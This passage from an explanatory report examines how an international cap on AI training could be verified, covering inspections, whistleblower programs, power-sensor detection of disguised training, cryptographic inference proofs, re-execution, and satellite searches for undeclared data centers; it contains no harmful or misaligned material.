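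Some of the necessary equipment is simple. Harack and colleagues mention that inspectors could identify chips by sticking glitter to them and photographing the pattern, if the registry needed only occasional updates. They also expect a visit to a data center to reveal fewer secrets than a visit to a missile site, because someone walking past a server can't see the model inside it. However, inspectors couldn't repeatedly examine millions of chips in detail. Inspections would be most useful for taking an initial inventory, checking equipment after maintenance, and making random or short-notice visits.

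In interviews, the Verifier could show employees parts of their employer's declaration and ask whether these match what they know. The International Atomic Energy Agency already interviews staff at nuclear sites. A whistleblower program could go further and require many employees to regularly visit an office that the Verifier controls. Because honest and dissatisfied employees would all go, a visit wouldn't identify anyone as an informant.

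Whistleblower programs are well established in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. How well they would work against a government is less clear, and depends largely on how many people know about the violation. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, a figure invented for illustration, a project with 500 people would have a 99 percent chance of exposure, but one with 20 people would have an 18 percent chance. The real chance could be lower because a state would choose its most loyal staff for a secret project.

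Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that the teams behind leading models could shrink as AI takes over engineering work, though people may still have to build and maintain the data centers.

### How ready each tool is

The table separates a tool's general use from its readiness to check a limit on AI training. "Prototyped" means someone has built or tested at least a limited version for AI.

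| Tool | Use today | Readiness for checking AI training | Date of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and Confidential Computing | Commercial chips | In use, but probably not secure enough against a state | July 2025 |
| Complete activity logs on chips | None | Prototyped in a limited form | July 2025 |
| Snapshots of model weights | None | Only described | July 2025 |
| Network taps | Business networks | Only described | July 2025 |
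| Power meters | Buildings and data centers | Available for coarse measurements | July 2025 |
| Compute accounting from sensors | None at the precision required | Only described | July 2025 |
| Re-execution | Research | Prototyped | July 2025 |
| Jointly trusted data center | None | Only described | July 2025 |
| Inspectors | Nuclear, chemical and missile treaties | Available once the parties agree on rules | August 2024 |
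| Interviews | Nuclear inspections | Available, with uncertain effectiveness | July 2025 |
| Whistleblower programs | Finance | Available, with uncertain effectiveness | July 2025 |

### "Possible" at what date?

The studies often use the present tense for systems that don't exist yet. The abstract of Harack and colleagues' report, published on July 3, 2025, describes verification of many agreements as possible without "speculative advances". This means that engineers could build the tools from known kinds of technology, not that they already have.

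In the report's summary table, the entry for rules on what data centers compute changes from "No" to "Yes" only after five years of serious effort. That period starts when the effort does, so it would end in January 2032 if governments began in January 2027.

Harack and colleagues also estimate that off-chip devices might take only "several months of focused efforts" to design, build and deploy. This estimate covers only the devices, whereas the longer estimate covers the whole system. For the scheme that relies on new network hardware, they write that many questions about difficulty, cost and time remain unanswered.

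According to Baker and colleagues, the reliability of the on-chip and off-chip layers depends on research progress rather than a set number of years. Even if a tap can be built in a few months, it is of little use unless someone can tell from its data whether a declaration is false.

Wasil and colleagues rank their ten methods by how much more research each one needs. Whistleblowers, customs data, financial intelligence and remote sensing need the least. Inspections and energy monitoring come next, and location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need the most. But the methods that need the least research are better at finding hidden sites and suspicious purchases than at showing what a known data center is computing. Inspectors would probably need activity logs from the chips to determine that, so this use of inspections can't begin until the logs are ready.

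### From declaration to verdict

The timing problem is easier to see in a complete scheme. Suppose a state declares a data center with 10,000 H100s under a training cap, and the Verifier uses the version of Harack and colleagues' proposal that relies on network devices. The table marks each step as present or future, based on the state of the tools in July 2025.

| Step | What happens | Present or future? |
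|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state reports the site, its chips and their work | Present |
| Inspection | Inspectors count the chips, trace the cables and install cameras | Present, once the parties agree on procedures |
| Recording | Network devices make fingerprints of all traffic | Future: engineers must design and build the devices |
| Selection | The Verifier chooses fingerprints at random, and the state supplies the data behind them | Present, but only useful after recording begins |
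| Matching | A neutral data center checks the data against the fingerprints | Future: the software exists, but the center doesn't |
| Analysis | The center re-executes samples and determines whether they belong to a forbidden run | Future: researchers must solve open problems |
| Verdict | The center reports whether the state complied | Future: requires all the earlier steps |

With the steps that are ready, the Verifier could count the chips at the site but couldn't determine whether the state has kept to the cap. The scheme therefore can't start until the slowest step is ready. If work on the network devices and the neutral data center began on the same day, and the devices took six months and the data center four years, the first verdict would come after four years, and spending more on the devices wouldn't bring it forward.

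These durations are illustrative, and the real timetable could be longer because some work has to happen in sequence. Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting a tool, then having leading security experts attack it, and only then mass-producing it. A device that took six months to develop, a year to test and a year to manufacture would be ready after two and a half years. If the experts found a serious flaw, developers would have to repeat part of the process.

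Harack and colleagues' other version uses the Confidential Computing features in existing chips, so it doesn't need new network devices. They think it could quickly cover an important share of AI computing. It still requires a neutral data center, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features it depends on could withstand an attack by a state.

An agreement could start with declarations and inspections and add the other steps later. Until then, the Verifier would have to rely mainly on employees and intelligence agencies to learn what the chips were doing.

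### The dependence on cryptography

Nearly all the technical steps assume that the underlying cryptography works. Secure boot relies on signatures to recognize approved software, and chips sign the certificates that describe their work. Network devices rely on fingerprints that nobody can match with false data. The Prover needs encryption to protect its models on the way to the neutral data center. Harack and colleagues defend this reliance by noting that the whole internet depends on cryptography, which they call "profoundly reliable".

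That reliability is still an assumption, because most of the algorithms in use are secure only as long as nobody finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problems behind them. If someone did, verification tools that share an algorithm could all fail at once.

The consequences would depend on which algorithm was weak. If a Prover could forge signatures, it could install software that a chip would wrongly accept as approved, or produce a certificate for a job that never ran. If it could create two sets of data with the same fingerprint, it could run the forbidden one and show inspectors the other. Weak encryption would mainly endanger an honest Prover, because rivals might be able to read its models.

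Harack and colleagues expect that some algorithms will need replacing because of the threat from quantum computers. They write that post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, could replace them with an overhead that is minor compared with the scale of AI computing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first finalized post-quantum standards in August 2024, so engineers already have algorithms to switch to.

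Replacing an algorithm is easiest in equipment that does not exist yet. New taps and sensors could use the post-quantum standards from the start. Harack and colleagues also suggest fingerprinting the same data with several algorithms, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them at once. Records that rely on a weak algorithm would need new fingerprints before anyone learned to exploit the weakness.

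Existing chips may be harder to fix. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often write a chip's first startup code permanently into the hardware. If that code checks signatures with a weak algorithm, a software update may not be able to replace the algorithm. Inspectors don't need digital signatures to count chips, interview staff or read a sealed power meter in person, so these checks could continue while engineers replaced those that rely on signatures.

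## What have tests of the tools shown?

When Baker et al. and Harack et al. published their studies in July 2025, many of the technical tools existed only as descriptions. Researchers have since tested several of them, mainly power sensors and cryptographic proofs. Most of these tests used a single chip, and none tried a complete verification scheme in a working data center.

### Recognizing training from a chip's power supply

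Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a measuring coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. For part of this time the chip was idle or running a finished model (inference), which both counted as declared activity. Most of the rest was training, some of it disguised.

The detector learned only from recordings of declared work and flagged any current that looked different. With this approach, the Verifier doesn't need to predict how an operator might disguise training. Scher and Thiergart had described the approach in 2024, but Kimpson found no earlier test of it with external sensors.

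Kimpson tried five ways to disguise prohibited training, including alternating it with inference and running both as parallel programs on the same chip. The detector analyzed the current in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows containing prohibited training.

Kimpson then ran the detector as a continuous monitor over a separate day of recordings. It raised an alarm whenever three of five successive windows looked wrong. The recordings of inference contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting five seconds to four minutes, and the monitor detected all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the others, the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

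An earlier experiment used a detector trained on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 1,610 five-second recordings on an H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data.

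They also tried four disguises, each time testing the detector on one it hadn't learned from. It caught at least 99 percent of training under three of them. The fourth inserted brief updates to a small set of added weights between long stretches of inference, and the detector caught only 48 to 88 percent of it, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for a short dip in power when the chip updates the weights raised this to at least 98 percent. Since Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, its success is weaker evidence of how the detector would handle a new one. Kimpson's recordings did not include this disguise.

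Detectors that learn from examples may also fail when conditions change. Kimpson ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on the new recordings. One detected all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also classified every window of prompt reading, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The other correctly classified nearly all the prompt reading as inference but completely missed the training in one of the three shared runs. Both studies used the same type of chip, so differences in workload and measuring equipment were enough to cause these errors.

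### What one alarm in 8.8 hours would mean

If a Verifier monitored 100,000 chips separately and each set off a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the Verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or 270,000 a day. Even at one minute each, dismissing them would take about 570 analysts working eight-hour days.

A single false alarm is too little evidence for this estimate. If false alarms occur randomly at a steady rate, the true rate could be 20 times lower than estimated or nearly five times higher, so 100,000 chips could produce anywhere from about 14,000 to 1.3 million false alarms a day.

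The false-alarm rate during inference is even more uncertain, because the chip ran inference for only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. It was idle for the other 8.35 hours, and the alarm came during that time. Kimpson calculates that no alarms in 28 minutes is compatible with up to 6.3 false alarms per hour of inference, which would mean 630,000 an hour across 100,000 busy chips. The true rate could also be close to zero. The test day included no prompt reading, so the experiment did not measure the false-alarm rate for prompt reading on new data.

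A better estimate would require far more recording. To show with 95 percent confidence that 100,000 chips would together raise no more than one false alarm a day, testers would need about 7.2 million chip-hours of declared work without an alarm. They could collect that much by monitoring 1,000 chips for 300 days, if alarms on different chips were independent.

A 100-day run at the draft treaty's cap would occupy about 290 H100s and should set off alarms on them repeatedly. The Verifier could therefore ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised repeated ones, which might greatly reduce its workload. But chips in the same data center often run the same software, so a harmless update could set off thousands of alarms at once and look like a violation. A test on one chip can't show how often that would happen.

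### Failures that raise no alarm

Kimpson's detector depends on reference recordings of declared work, which the Verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. Some train the detector to recognize declared work, and the others set the threshold for how unusual a window must be before the detector flags it.

If the Verifier leaves a type of declared work out of both sets of recordings, the problem is obvious. When idle time was left out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle. But when Kimpson included idle time only in the recordings that set the threshold, the detector treated very unusual windows as normal. It missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so the Verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

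An operator could cause this kind of failure deliberately by running some training while the Verifier makes the reference recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to 28 minutes of threshold recordings reduced detection of one hidden run to zero.

The Verifier can check the monitor by running some training openly to see whether the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the mistake with idle time, because the monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training windows. It would not have exposed the 90 seconds of added training, because the monitor still flagged more than 99.6 percent of ordinary training while missing the hidden run. The test therefore has to resemble the disguise a violator would use, so the Verifier must still do some of the guessing that the method was meant to avoid.

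The reference recordings also have to cover several days. In an exploratory test, the method flagged 29 percent of permitted inference from other days when its reference was a short recording from a single session. Kimpson recommends spreading the recordings over several sessions and having the Verifier make sure the operator can't train during them. The method therefore requires more cooperation than just allowing a sensor to be clamped onto a cable.

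An alarm shows only that the chip did something the operator hadn't declared. Undeclared non-AI test programs, such as matrix multiplications, also set off the monitor's alarm almost continuously. An alarm would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation, like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards.

### How much hidden work can a power meter rule out?

Besides identifying what kind of work a chip is doing, the Verifier needs to measure how much it has done, which is called compute accounting. One proposal was to estimate the number of operations from the electricity used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on Nvidia's older A100 chip. Mauricio Baker was also the lead author of the 2025 study that described the method.

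The energy a chip uses per operation varies. In the measurements, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on how many bits the chip used to represent each number. A cheater could do the declared work with as little energy as possible, let the Verifier assume that it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

The researchers calculated the most hidden work that a perfect meter might miss, as a share of the chip's capacity. It is the smaller of two limits:

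- Energy: h × (r₁ − r₂) ÷ r₃ + b
- Time: (1 − h) × g

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of capacity that the declared work uses | 0.42 (the worst case) |
| r₁ | Highest energy cost of a declared operation | 2.19 picojoules |
| r₂ | Lowest energy cost of a declared operation | 1.10 picojoules |
| r₃ | Lowest energy cost of a hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| b | Allowance for varying idle power | 0.26 |
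| g | Speed of hidden work relative to declared work | 2 |

The values are based on the assumption that the Verifier can confirm which number format the declared work used, which narrows the range of possible energy use. Both limits then come to 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work might use a faster format.

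This upper limit is deliberately cautious. It assumes that every quantity can take the value most favorable to the cheater at the same time, and it bases the energy needed for hidden work on multiplying zeros, which would be useless for training. But the researchers also constructed a specific schedule that matched the expected energy use and still hid at least 41 percent.

The upper limit falls to 5.9 percent if the Verifier can also re-execute the declared work under known conditions and restrict the operator in other ways. If the same share applied to 10,000 H100s over 100 days, it would be about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is five times the draft treaty's cap but 0.5 percent of the highest proposed caps. A power meter might therefore be useful under a high cap, as long as re-execution works, but it would be too imprecise under a low one.

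Kimpson and colleagues also took these measurements under favorable conditions. They read the chip's built-in energy counter instead of an external meter, and they couldn't control the chip's clock speed. They have yet to extend the measurements to external meters and groups of chips.

### Monitoring a whole site with one meter

A single meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than 100,000 probes. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that inference lacks.

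*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as its speed changes. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

The researchers tried eight disguises, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the method. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, 1,000 monitored sites would produce about one false alarm a day, which a Verifier could easily investigate.

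However, all these results come from simulated data. The researchers had no measurements from a real data center, so they adapted a published model of training power and built their own model of inference. The main results assume that nothing between the chips and the meter smooths out the rhythm in power use, although the researchers tested some exceptions. Other work with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms. The simulated results are a strong reason to test the method at a real site, but the detection rates might be quite different there.

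### Proving which model produced an answer

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, so a provider that has published a fingerprint of a model's weights can prove that a particular reply came from that model without revealing the weights.

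The main obstacle to such proofs has been the amount of computation they require. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), existing systems could take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) a second on one H100 GPU. The test used Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

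Producing a proof still takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing the reply, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Proving every reply would therefore be impractical for a large service. But FlashProve creates proofs after the replies are produced, so the Verifier could pick replies at random to be proved. Proving one in every 1,000 would add about 7 percent to the chip time at the lower figure. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds.

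Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the prototype also limits requests to 1,024 tokens, whereas real ones are often much longer. The developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but they don't guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

The larger problem for a training limit is that FlashProve's proofs cover inference, not training, and don't show that the chips did nothing else. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs using little compute, which could leave capacity free for hidden work. Anthropic presents FlashProve only as a possible part of "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

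FlashProve does support a narrower claim in the feasibility studies, that a Prover can show something about a secret model without handing over the model. It does this at a realistic model size and without relying on the chip's security features.

### Re-executing work that never comes out quite the same

Re-execution is complicated because running the same AI program twice can produce slightly different results. Chips round their numbers, so the order of additions matters. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round it to 1,010. An AI chip adds up millions of numbers in parallel, and the order can change between runs.

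A verifier could make the original training run and the rerun match exactly, or accept results that are close enough. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to make them match. An auditor trains the model again while controlling the source of the differences. If the final results disagree, the auditor and the developer compare fingerprints of the weights from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half where the runs diverged, and so on. For a run with a million steps, about 20 comparisons would find the step where they diverged.

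This shows that training can be re-executed despite rounding differences. But repeating an entire run doubles the computing, so a treaty Verifier would want to repeat only samples of it. Exact arithmetic also doesn't stop a Prover from forging the record.

*TOPLOC* (2025) checks inference and accepts close matches rather than exact ones. While the model generates text, the program saves small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Other computers can later use these to check whether someone changed the model or the prompt, with a fraction of the original computing. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report mentions a more recent prototype by Roy Rinberg, who also helped develop FlashProve, that deals with differences between runs of the same model.

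Accepting close matches leaves some room for cheating. If several slightly different outputs all pass, an operator can choose between them to send hidden information, such as the updates that chips need to exchange during training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes three standards and argues that a scheme allowing inference but not training would have to meet at least one of them:

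- Re-execution of outputs reduces the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01 percent.
- The operator proves what the chips were doing for more than 95 percent of their computation or memory.
- The Verifier erases the chips' memory every few minutes.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of the three thresholds. These thresholds are one person's judgment, based on current training methods, but they suggest that a demonstration can verify a model's identity well without being good enough to detect hidden training. Even in the best case for power metering, 5.9 percent of capacity could remain unexplained, slightly more than the second threshold allows.

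### Network taps and Amodo's hardware

Network taps have less experimental support. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes them the default way to collect evidence, which the Verifier would then sample and examine on computers with no outside connection. The paper gives a detailed design but doesn't test it, so the problem of interpreting the recorded traffic remains open.

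In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, published in TIME in August, Perrigo (2026) described the people building this equipment as a small group of engineers. One of the companies involved, Amodo Design, hosted the H200s for both supply-current experiments. Sharing equipment makes research cheaper, but it also means the two experiments don't show whether the method works on other hardware.

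Amodo has also argued publicly for such tools. Its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) reports that on July 28, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on them. The request shows that developers are interested, but not that the tools work, and Amodo has a commercial reason to promote them.

### What physical attacks mean for on-chip checks

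Researchers with physical access have defeated the security features of commercial chips. Such attacks matter more for a treaty than for ordinary cloud computing, because a treaty's Prover owns the building and can work on the chips undisturbed for months. A cloud customer mainly worries about outsiders and dishonest employees.

A signed log from a chip is therefore weak evidence unless the Verifier also protects the chip with a sealed enclosure, cameras or frequent inspections. This weakness applies to both Shavit's snapshots and the version of Harack and colleagues' scheme that relies on Confidential Computing in existing chips.

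Apart from the problem of physical attacks, current versions of Confidential Computing are typically unsuitable for large-scale training, according to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report.

External sensors don't depend on the chip's security, but they need protection too. In Kimpson's experiment, the operator could run any software on the chip but couldn't touch the probe.

### From one chip to a treaty

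The table compares the conditions in these tests with those that a Verifier would face under a training cap.

| Condition | In the tests | Under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | One per current probe; a whole site only in simulation | About 290 H100s for a 100-day run at the lowest cap, 290,000 at the highest |
| Opponent | Researchers trying a few disguises | A state that can study the detector and adapt |
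| Duration | 23.4 hours of current in Kimpson's experiment | Months for a run, years for the agreement |
| Workloads | One small model in Kimpson's experiment; 17 models, one at a time, in Gargiulo and Kulp's | Many models and customers, often with legal training alongside inference |
| Confidentiality | FlashProve conceals the weights; the sensor tests did not measure leaks | No useful secrets reach the other side |

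Researchers could mostly close the gap in duration by recording more chips for longer, which would take money and access to a data center but no new idea. Much of FlashProve's overhead could also be reduced without a new idea. Sampling already makes the proofs less demanding, and faster software could reduce the overhead further. Moving to more chips is partly a matter of scale too, but nobody knows how well a probe would work on several chips at once. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and fitted on one chip, while a frontier model needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Their current may look different, which could make it easier or harder to recognize.

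An operator who adjusted disguises to fool the detector would be harder to catch, but Kimpson tested only five disguises chosen in advance. Catching five or even 50 disguises doesn't show that every disguise would fail. Researchers could learn more by giving independent teams the detector and a reward for beating it, but this would only provide evidence about what those teams could find.

Disguising a training run also seems to require too little extra time or computing to deter a government. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a run would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long. In the simulated data center, the disguise that worked best required up to 3.7 times as much computing. Both are far below the factor of more than 100 that Scher and Thiergart wanted. A state could probably accept these increases if it found a reliable disguise,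 though most of the disguises in these tests didn't work reliably.

With mixed workloads, recording hundreds of types of declared work instead of three is a matter of scale, at least if the list doesn't change every week. But a cap allows some training, so detecting training isn't enough. A sensor that recognizes training on one chip can't show whether 290 chips in different rooms are working on the same model. That requires evidence from the training records or network traffic, and checking either for deception is still an unsolved problem.

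The need to keep models confidential may limit how much detail the sensors can record. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover a neural network's design and even its weights. A probe that measures current very precisely could therefore help a rival steal the model it is monitoring. A probe that samples less often might reduce this risk, and their detector performed almost as well when they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. They did not measure how much a rival could still learn at the lower rate.

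Training still has no equivalent of FlashProve at a realistic scale. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report mentions groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that want to extend zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computation used in training. Such a proof could show that a declared run stayed below the cap without revealing the model, but it wouldn't show that the Prover had declared every run.

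## Can undeclared data centers be found?

The sensors and proofs in these tests work only on chips that the Verifier already knows about. A clamp on a power cable may reveal hidden training at a declared site, but the Verifier can't install one at a site it hasn't found. Suppose the Verifier would catch 99 percent of violations at declared sites but only 30 percent at secret ones. A state that planned to cheat would use a secret site, so its chance of getting caught would be 30 percent, and better sensors at declared sites wouldn't raise it. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if hidden facilities go undetected, the Verifier monitors "only the compute that actors choose to show".

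Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states tracked every new chip from the factory into a monitored site, the Verifier would need to search for undeclared data centers only when the agreement began, because nobody could supply a secret site with new chips afterward. But a site missed in the first search could keep running the chips it already had.

### The signs of a data center

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data center needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the features analysts can identify in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground. The main halls are large buildings, usually with flat, pale roofs. Backup generators stand in regular rows beside them, often with an electrical substation nearby. Cooling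 towers form rectangular clusters with large round fans.

Construction can also reveal a data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group tracks large AI data centers, notes that these sites open in stages over months or years. Even free, low-resolution satellite images can show land clearing and new buildings, so analysts may have a long time to notice a big project before it is finished.

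These signs are clearest at very large sites. The Federation of American Scientists mainly studied data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. Smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centers and may not have the same recognizable layout. Most of the patterns also come from American sites, and layouts vary between countries.

Searching electricity records is a second way to find undeclared data centers. A data center draws a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods that need no permission, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the records belong to the utility companies. A foreign Verifier would need the companies' cooperation, which a hostile government could prevent. A government can also close its airspace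 to aircraft and drones, which take sharper pictures than satellites.

Investigators might also find a large site through its many workers, its building permits or its suppliers. A small site employs fewer people and attracts less attention. Sales records can show who bought a batch of chips, but not where the buyer installed them, and they miss illegal sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls.

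Two other kinds of intelligence, network monitoring and close-range sensing, are of limited use for a broad search. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the site, so someone monitoring outside connections would see only occasional, modest transfers. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a particular place, including an underground one, but can't be used to search a whole country.

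### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs weaken as a facility shrinks. The table gives their main comparisons and uses their approximation of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else uses power in a similar way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers on a very large scale | The largest data centers, some cryptocurrency mines |
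| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, millions of other businesses |

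Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of 10,000 or more mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is trying to hide them. A 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square meters, but its cooling towers would be unusual for such a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

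A cooling tower alone isn't enough to identify a data center, because even if only 3 percent of buildings have one, that is 30,000 in every million. Analysts would have to distinguish the tall ground-level arrays that a 10 MW site needs from the smaller rooftop units on some ordinary buildings. Power records could narrow the list, but they wouldn't be enough either, because cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power. The United States has at least 137 of these mines, which draw an average of 75 MW each at full capacity.

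At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a site no longer needs cooling towers, and its chillers look like those of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-meter container. Its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of American commercial buildings, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it doesn't look distinctive from outside. Its electricity use isn't distinctive either. To find a site that small, the Verifier would have to rely on informants, intercepted communications or records of the chips.

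All of this assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. If a state tries to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They give no probabilities and say that the effects of concealment are very uncertain. A government deciding whether to sign would want a probability, because "cannot be ruled out" could describe either a 2 percent or a 60 percent chance that such a site stays hidden.

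The next table shows how long one site of each size would take to reach the proposed caps if its chips ran at 40 percent of full speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

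Only the largest of these data centers could exceed the highest caps within a year, whereas 100 chips in a container could exceed the draft treaty's. Satellites are therefore a reasonable basis for enforcing the highest caps but a poor one for the lowest.

### The evidence for the 10 MW line

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single piece of open research. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier that detects data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. At least one of the four was a small university cluster.

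Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites were in the sample, and a perfect score means little without that number. If the classifier recognized ten out of ten large sites, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 50 out of 50, the lower limit would be 94 percent. These calculations also assume that the sample was representative of the sites a Verifier would be looking for, which is doubtful if those sites are secret.

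The misses are weak evidence too. A program that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The largest site the program missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the misses don't show whether it starts to fail at 4 MW, 9 MW or somewhere between. The main support for a threshold near 10 MW is the separate argument that large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the test shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size.

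Finding a data center in a country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. At the lowest commercial price the Federation of American Scientists gives, about $15 per square kilometer, one set of images covering all of China would cost roughly $144 million. Sharper images cost more, but a major government could afford them. Sorting through millions of buildings would be harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the classifier mistook something else for a data center.

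As chips become more efficient, the smallest site that satellites can reliably find will also have more computing capacity. Satellites detect cooling equipment, so the limit depends on how much power a site uses, not how many chips it has. If new chips did three times as much work per watt as an H100, a site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s would draw about 3.3 MW, hardly more than the largest site the classifier missed. The smallest site that satellites could reliably find would then have the capacity of 30,000 H100s instead of 10,000. Better image analysis could lower the limit, but nobody has published a test showing how far.

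### What the public search has found

Epoch AI runs the most extensive public search for large AI data centers, using satellite images, permits and other documents. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it had identified the sites of 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, leaving about 17 million at sites it hadn't catalogued.

Most of those 17 million chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could verify from public sources, so it left out many ordinary commercial ones. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. A treaty would also require states to declare their sites, which would account for many of the chips before any search began.

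The 15 percent figure measures only what one small research group's public project has catalogued. Intelligence agencies should be able to find more, because they have better satellites, can intercept communications and can recruit people who work at a site or supply it.

But the figure may also make searching look easier than it would be, because Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from news reports, earlier research or company documents, and then uses satellite images to confirm the details. It told 404 Media that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news, rumors or databases. A government site that stayed secret would be one of them. The Federation of American Scientists' two case studies, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, also began with announced projects. They revealed differences between the companies' statements and the construction visible from space, so they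 are good evidence that satellites can check a declaration, but much weaker evidence that satellites can find a site nobody has mentioned.

After finding a building, verifiers would still need to determine what computing hardware it contains. The Federation of American Scientists cites an argument by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside, but replies that images still allow broad estimates of a site's capacity. A broad estimate might be enough to justify requesting an inspection under a treaty, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

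### How long could a secret project last?

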